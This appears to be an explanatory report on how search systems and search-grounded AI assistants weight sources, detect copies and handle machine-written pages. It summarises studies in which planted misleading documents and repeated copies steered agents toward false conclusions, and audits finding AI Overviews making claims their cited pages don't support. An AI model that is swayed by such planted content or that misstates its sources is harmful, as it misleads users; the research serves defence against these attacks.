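Google allows machine-written pages in its results, and its policy since 2023 has been to judge pages by quality, regardless of how they were produced. Its spam rules prohibit "scaled content abuse", which means publishing large numbers of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. Seer Interactive's *Google Is Not Going to Stop Ranking Your Claude-Assisted Content* reports that Google Search has announced no change in response to text watermarks, though Seer is a marketing agency whose clients would like that to be true. Google has the key to its own watermark, so it could in principle test crawled pages for Gemini's text without anyone's permission.

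In November 2025 Kagi, a small paid search engine, introduced SlopStop, which lets users report pages they believe are AI-generated. Kagi lowers the ranking of sites that publish mostly AI-generated material. Judging whole sites avoids some of the errors of judging single pages, but it is less effective for large platforms that host both human and machine-written posts.

### Is origin the right thing to filter?

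Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote a page, not whether the page is right. Suppose 15% of the machine-written pages in the cooked rice example give a wrong answer, compared with 10% of the human ones. Filtering would lower the share of wrong pages from 11.5% to 10.6%, but it would remove about 190 accurate pages along with 33 wrong ones. If 40% of the machine-written pages were wrong, the same filter would lower the share from 19% to 13.5%. It isn't clear which case is more realistic, because Dolezal and colleagues, who checked claims on web pages, didn't report separate error rates for human and machine-written pages.

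Origin is also hard to define. The think tank CEPA says AI can be anything from a spellchecker to a ghostwriter, and most uses fall in between. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press offices could put an AI mark on their own drafts by having Claude clean up or translate them. Anthropic says light proofreading usually adds too few new words for the watermark to be detected, but translation adds plenty. A filter based on watermarks could therefore drop a food agency's guidance because Claude translated it, and keep the shop's article because it was written by a model that doesn't watermark its text.

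Filtering by origin would also miss human-written pages that repeat a model's answer, such as the article whose writer got a list of the best films from ChatGPT. These are good reasons not to remove pages just because a model wrote them. Origin is more useful for judging whether sources are independent. Ten machine-written reviews may all come from a single model's answer, and an assistant that knew this could avoid treating them as ten separate opinions, though human-written reviews can share a source too.

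A watermark is more useful than a detector here because it shows which company's model was involved. OpenAI could check the pages that ChatGPT retrieves for OpenAI's own watermark and give marked pages less weight as support for the answer. In Druck and Smith's simulations, a single self-authored article could start a collapse, so even a check that caught only unedited copies might prevent some loops. It would still miss text generated before watermarking began and API text without a mark. In its descriptions of its watermark, Anthropic doesn't mention using it to check the pages that Claude retrieves.

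## Weighting sources by reliability

Source weighting lets a search system give sources more influence on its rankings or answers when it estimates that they are more reliable. The system doesn't need to know who wrote a page, so an accurate machine-written page can count for more than a false human-written one. For this to work, the system needs an estimate of reliability that publishers can't easily fake, and it has to recognize when several pages repeat the same source.

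### Where weights can apply

A search-grounded assistant can apply weights at four points between crawling the web and writing an answer:

1. When it builds its index, it can leave a site out. A missing page can't affect any answer, so wrongly excluding a good site is costly.
2. When it ranks pages, it can multiply each page's relevance by a weight. If the food agency's page on cooked rice has a relevance of 0.7 and a weight of 0.9, it scores 0.63. The shop's article, with a relevance of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, scores 0.45.
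3. When it selects passages, it can drop near-duplicates or limit the number from one site.
4. When the model writes the answer, the system can put a reliability label next to each passage, or have the model answer from each source separately and then take a weighted vote.

Google's rules against scaled content abuse apply at the first two points, because Google can rank offending sites lower or remove them from its results. In January 2025, Google told the people who rate its search results to give the lowest rating to pages whose main content was copied or AI-generated with little effort, originality or added value. Google uses these ratings to evaluate its ranking systems, not to rank individual pages.

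### Five copies against two independent pages

Suppose an assistant retrieves seven pages on how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Five say two weeks, but all five copied the claim from one blog post. The other two, from a food agency and a small cooking site that worked independently, say four days. Assume the agency is right 90% of the time, and the cooking site and the blog are each right 60% of the time.

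| Method | Votes for two weeks | Votes for four days |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per page | 5 | 2 |
| Pages weighted by reliability | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Copies merged, one vote per origin | 1 | 2 |
| Copies merged and weighted | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Merging the copies changes the result, which weighting alone doesn't do. The weights become useful once the copies are merged. If another independent blog also said two weeks, the unweighted vote would be tied at 2–2, but the weighted vote would still favor four days by 1.5 to 1.2.

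Using reliability directly as the weight gives the agency too little influence. With two possible answers and independent errors, the best weight for a source that is right with probability *p* is

$$w=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This gives the agency a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41. The five unmerged copies would then lose 2.03 to 2.60, but two more copies would be enough to win. Better weights therefore raise the number of copies needed to win, but copying can still work, and generating another copy costs very little.

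Repetition also sways language models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed on one fact about an invented person, product or place. When the tables named their sources, the models generally favored government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government table against two identical tables from social media users. All 13 models now favored the social media version, and the average shift was 34 percentage points.

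The shift was almost as large (30 points) when both tables came from the same user, so the models were responding to repetition rather than to a real majority. When the researchers merged the two tables into one and listed both users above it, the shift fell to 6 points and the models favored the government again.

Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough, and training worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repeated tables, and also prompted it to consider credibility. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33 points to 7. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, and the results could differ for answers in full sentences.

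### Recognizing copies

A standard way to find near-duplicates is to split each page into overlapping sequences of, say, five words and calculate the share of all sequences that appear in both pages. An exact copy scores 1. If a publisher replaces a quarter of the words at random, the score falls to 0.13 because most sequences no longer match. A language model can easily rewrite a page more thoroughly than that.

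The system can compare meanings instead, but two reliable pages that independently give the same answer will also look alike, and merging them would discard real confirmation. Schuster and colleagues warn that removing duplicates in a realistic system is not trivial and should take the source into account. For instance, if a blog copies the food agency's guidance, the system should keep the agency's page, even if it found the blog first.

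Diversity-aware ranking avoids deciding which pages are copies. One long-established method, maximal marginal relevance, fills the list one page at a time and picks the page with the highest value of

$$\lambda\cdot\text{relevance}-(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{similarity to the closest page already chosen}$$

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the list already contains one copy of the blog post. Another copy has a relevance of 0.89 and a similarity of 0.95 to the first, so it scores 0.34. The agency's page has a relevance of only 0.80, but its similarity is 0.60, so it scores 0.38 and ranks second. The method favors pages that differ from those already listed, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The false copy still ranks first, and a page with a wrong answer can rank higher because that answer is unusual.

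### Estimating reliability from agreement

Checking every site by hand would take too long, so some systems estimate reliability from how often sources agree. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a method that starts with equal weights and repeats two steps:

1. The model answers a set of test questions separately from each source's documents, and a weighted vote picks the winning answer to each question.
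2. Each source's reliability becomes the share of its answers that matched the winners, not counting questions it had no information on. These values set the weights for the next vote.

In one example, six sources are consulted about when a television series returns. Three have no information, two give November 2018 and one gives November 2017. A simple majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The two sources that give 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, while the one that gives 2017 has 0.89, so a vote weighted by reliability picks 2017.

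The method can also limit computation when there are many sources by checking them in order of reliability and stopping after it finds four with relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, this cut the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

In a small test on real claims, the estimates were close to the fact-checkers' verdicts. One politician had an estimated reliability of 0.18 and a true rate of 0.17, another had 0.54 and 0.61, and an X account that posts breaking news had 0.66 and 0.74. The news account was harder to assess because few other sources covered its recent claims, and the same problem would arise with specialized subjects.

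Copying can make these estimates rank worse sites above better ones. Suppose seven sites answer questions that each have two possible answers. Five copy one origin that is right 60% of the time, and the other two are independent and right 90% of the time. The five copies win every vote, so the method gives them a reliability of 100%. An independent site matches the winner only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), so the method rates the better sites as much less reliable. Repeating the steps won't correct this because the copies keep winning, so a system has to find the copies before it counts agreement.

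A system can also estimate a source's reliability from user feedback. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that raises a source's score when the source contributes to correct answers and lowers it after errors. This works only if users notice the errors, which they are unlikely to do on subjects they know little about.

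### Weights and labels based on the type of source

A simpler approach assigns a fixed weight to each type of source. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied relevance scores by 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated pages. In a test with 120 health documents and ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%.

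The weights did much less to keep out false documents. The collection's ten misleading documents, labeled as AI-generated or user-generated, took 14 of the 50 places in the top-five lists, down from 16, though they gained places on two queries. Most of the improvement in relevance therefore came from replacing other documents, which was possible only because the relevant documents in this collection tended to have trusted labels.

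The test also depended on correct labels, and the weights became less effective when the researchers gave false documents more prestigious ones. Few machine-written pages on the web carry a label, as described in the previous section. A fixed weight of 0.30 would also penalize a correct AI-generated page as heavily as a false one.

Credibility labels in the prompt can help or hurt a model's answers. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, tested models on 480 news questions where at least half of the supplied articles were fake. Labeling each article's credibility as high, medium or low raised ChatGPT's score from 0.23 to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the score of Llama 2 70B, an open model, from 0.43 to 0.28.

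The team then trained models on about 15,000 examples with credibility labels and explanations of how to use them. A trained version of Mistral 7B scored 0.61, compared with 0.32 for an ordinary version given the same labels in its prompt. These models are several years old, and newer ones may need less training to use labels. The test was also a best case, because the researchers had created the fake articles and knew which ones to mark as unreliable.

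Giving a whole document one reliability label hides differences between its claims. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) break documents into single facts, such as "cooked rice – keeps in the fridge for – four days", and combine each fact's relevance with a credibility score. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on three sets of questions with planted misinformation. But a language model assigns the credibility scores, and Hwang and colleagues object to relying on a model's own knowledge in this way, because retrieval is meant to supply what the model doesn't know.

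### How models respond to a publisher's name

Even without explicit reliability weights, a publisher's name can affect what a model selects. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models consistently preferred some named sources over others. These preferences were stronger in larger models and varied more among news outlets than among scientific journals or online shops.

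In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that searched for products, hotels and scientific papers. They compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. Every model favored some websites and avoided others, and these were mostly the same sites across models. For example, ten of the 12 favored Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

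The team then looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other. When only one item was selected, the models chose the worse item 68% of the time if it came from a favored site and the better one came from an avoided site. With the sites reversed, they chose the worse item 2% of the time. (These are medians across models and domains.)

Part of this preference comes from the source's name. When the researchers swapped the displayed sources and left the text unchanged, each model selected products more often under a favored site's name, by 19 to 65 percentage points. For scientific papers, the difference was 9 to 21 points.

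Training can make a model prefer certain sources. Researchers trained three small models to choose the better of two products, and in 80% of the training examples the better one came from the same invented shop. Afterward, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. An assistant could similarly learn to favor well-known publishers. This would often help, but the assistant might also favor them on subjects where they are no better than others.

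These experiments measured choices between items, not between conflicting facts. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that run many searches and write long reports would endorse false conclusions. For 100 research tasks, they generated documents supporting a false conclusion, varying the writing style and the apparent standing of the source institution. They added these documents to the agents' search results, or supplied them as files for Gemini Deep Research, and counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion.

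| Misleading documents | Open-source agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-standing institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-standing institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-standing institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Style of a scientific paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Style of a blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| Style of a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Style of a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

Most of these tests used three misleading documents, but even with only one, the open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 54.7% of reports. Gemini's results may differ partly because a system could reasonably give more weight to files from its user than to pages it finds on the web.

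Gemini was much less likely to accept a claim from a low-standing institution, which is usually sensible. But anyone can give a page an impressive institutional name and format it like a scientific paper. Reliability estimates should therefore depend on evidence from outside the page, such as the hosting site's record.

The researchers had kept only documents that five models with search access all classified as false when asked to check them. Those five included the three models that ran the open-source agents, so the agents probably didn't fail for lack of available evidence. Telling one of the open-source agents to verify its sources lowered the rate at which it endorsed false conclusions from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model it used. Having a second agent check the finished report instead lowered the rate to 20–58%. Using both defenses worked best for two of the three models but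 was worse than either one alone for the third.

### Do AI Overviews cite the pages that Google ranks highly?

Google says its AI Overviews show information "backed up by top web results". Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by running 55,393 trending searches from a US location in March and April 2026. Google displayed an AI Overview for 13.7% of them. On average, 29.8% of the websites that an AI Overview cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results.

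This figure understates the difference from ordinary ranking, because the researchers counted about 32 links per first page. Only 48.0% of the cited websites appeared in the top ten results, and 31.5% in the top five. The researchers also counted a match when the AI Overview cited a different page on the same site.

Other audits found similar gaps. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) tested medical questions and found that AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in the top five ordinary results. Those shared pages made up 27% of everything the AI Overviews cited. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit of 11,500 queries in which Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini had few sources in common, and the two AI systems favored content owned by Google.

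Whether the cited sites are more reliable depends on which ordinary results one compares them with. Xu and colleagues used credibility scores from 0 to 1 that combine ratings by experts and the public:

| Ordinary results compared | AI Overview sources | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| Top three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| Top five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Top ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
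| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

AI Overviews did much better than the first page of results as a whole, partly because half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14.2% of the AI Overviews' links. AI Overviews did slightly worse than the top three results, where users are most likely to look. This may explain why *Does the Citation Matter?*, which used only the top five results, found that AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers more often than ordinary search did, and government and academic health sites less often.

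The websites that AI Overviews cited from outside the first page of search results were no less credible than the cited websites that appeared on it, with average scores of 0.757 and 0.724. Scores were available for only 60% of the AI Overviews' sources and 49% of the first-page links. Most of the links without a score led to social platforms or to sites owned by brands, such as nfl.com.

An assistant can also summarize a credible source inaccurately. Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims in AI Overviews against the cited pages and found that the pages didn't support 11.0% of them. The true figure could be as low as about 5%, because the team did not collect social media pages, which may have supported some of the claims. The error rate was largely unrelated to the sources' credibility, so better source weighting would not fix these errors.

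The study did not test who wrote the cited pages. *User First Intelligence* mentions an audit by Kakimov and colleagues that did, using questions about subjects such as health and money. In that audit, AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers accounted for the documents' rank. If this result holds more widely, weighting sources at the ranking stage wouldn't be enough, because the later choice of citations could still favor machine-written pages.

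### What weighting costs

New and specialized sites would lose visibility, because a site with no record can't have a high reliability score. In the tests by Song and colleagues, items generally lost more by coming from an avoided site than they gained by coming from a favored one. Strong weights could also direct most citations to a few publishers. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), one host received 27.1% of the source links in Baidu's Chinese-language AI answers, compared with 6.6% for the top host in Google's. The audit doesn't attribute this concentration to reliability weighting.

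A system can reduce the disadvantage to little-known sites by distinguishing a lack of evidence from evidence of unreliability. It could give an unknown site a neutral weight, estimate reliability separately for each subject, and reserve some places in its results for sites it hasn't yet assessed. A specialist on rice storage could then rank well on that subject without being known for anything else. Spammers would also benefit, because they can register a new domain whenever an old one loses its standing.

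Weights also can't promote pages the assistant isn't allowed to read. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite a 2025 study that found reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that publish misinformation do. Publishers have a financial reason to block crawlers. Xu and colleagues describe a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and they found advertising on at least half of the pages AI Overviews cited.

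Google is harder to block because, during the study, publishers could keep their pages out of AI Overviews only with settings that also affected their ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues suggest licensing agreements, revenue sharing and more prominent links as possible remedies. These could give reputable publishers a reason to allow access, but smaller sites may have little power to negotiate.

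A good score for a whole domain can also cover pages that don't deserve it, since many often-cited domains let almost anyone post. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a single article on a frequently cited platform affected assistants' citations more than over 20 similar posts on platforms they seldom cited. Scoring smaller parts of a site helps. In the AI Overviews study, for example, Facebook's news section has a credibility score of 0.833, while the rest of Facebook has 0.407. Scores for individual authors would be more precise, but most authors have too few checked claims for a reliable estimate.

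Weighting helps least in a data void. If only one page matches a query, it ranks first even with a weight of 0.30. In the voting system by Hwang and colleagues, sources without relevant information don't count, so one planted page could decide the answer. The assistant would need to warn the user or decline to answer when the evidence falls below a minimum standard. Models don't reliably apply such a standard themselves. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 5%, although nothing in the two conflicting tables could settle the question.
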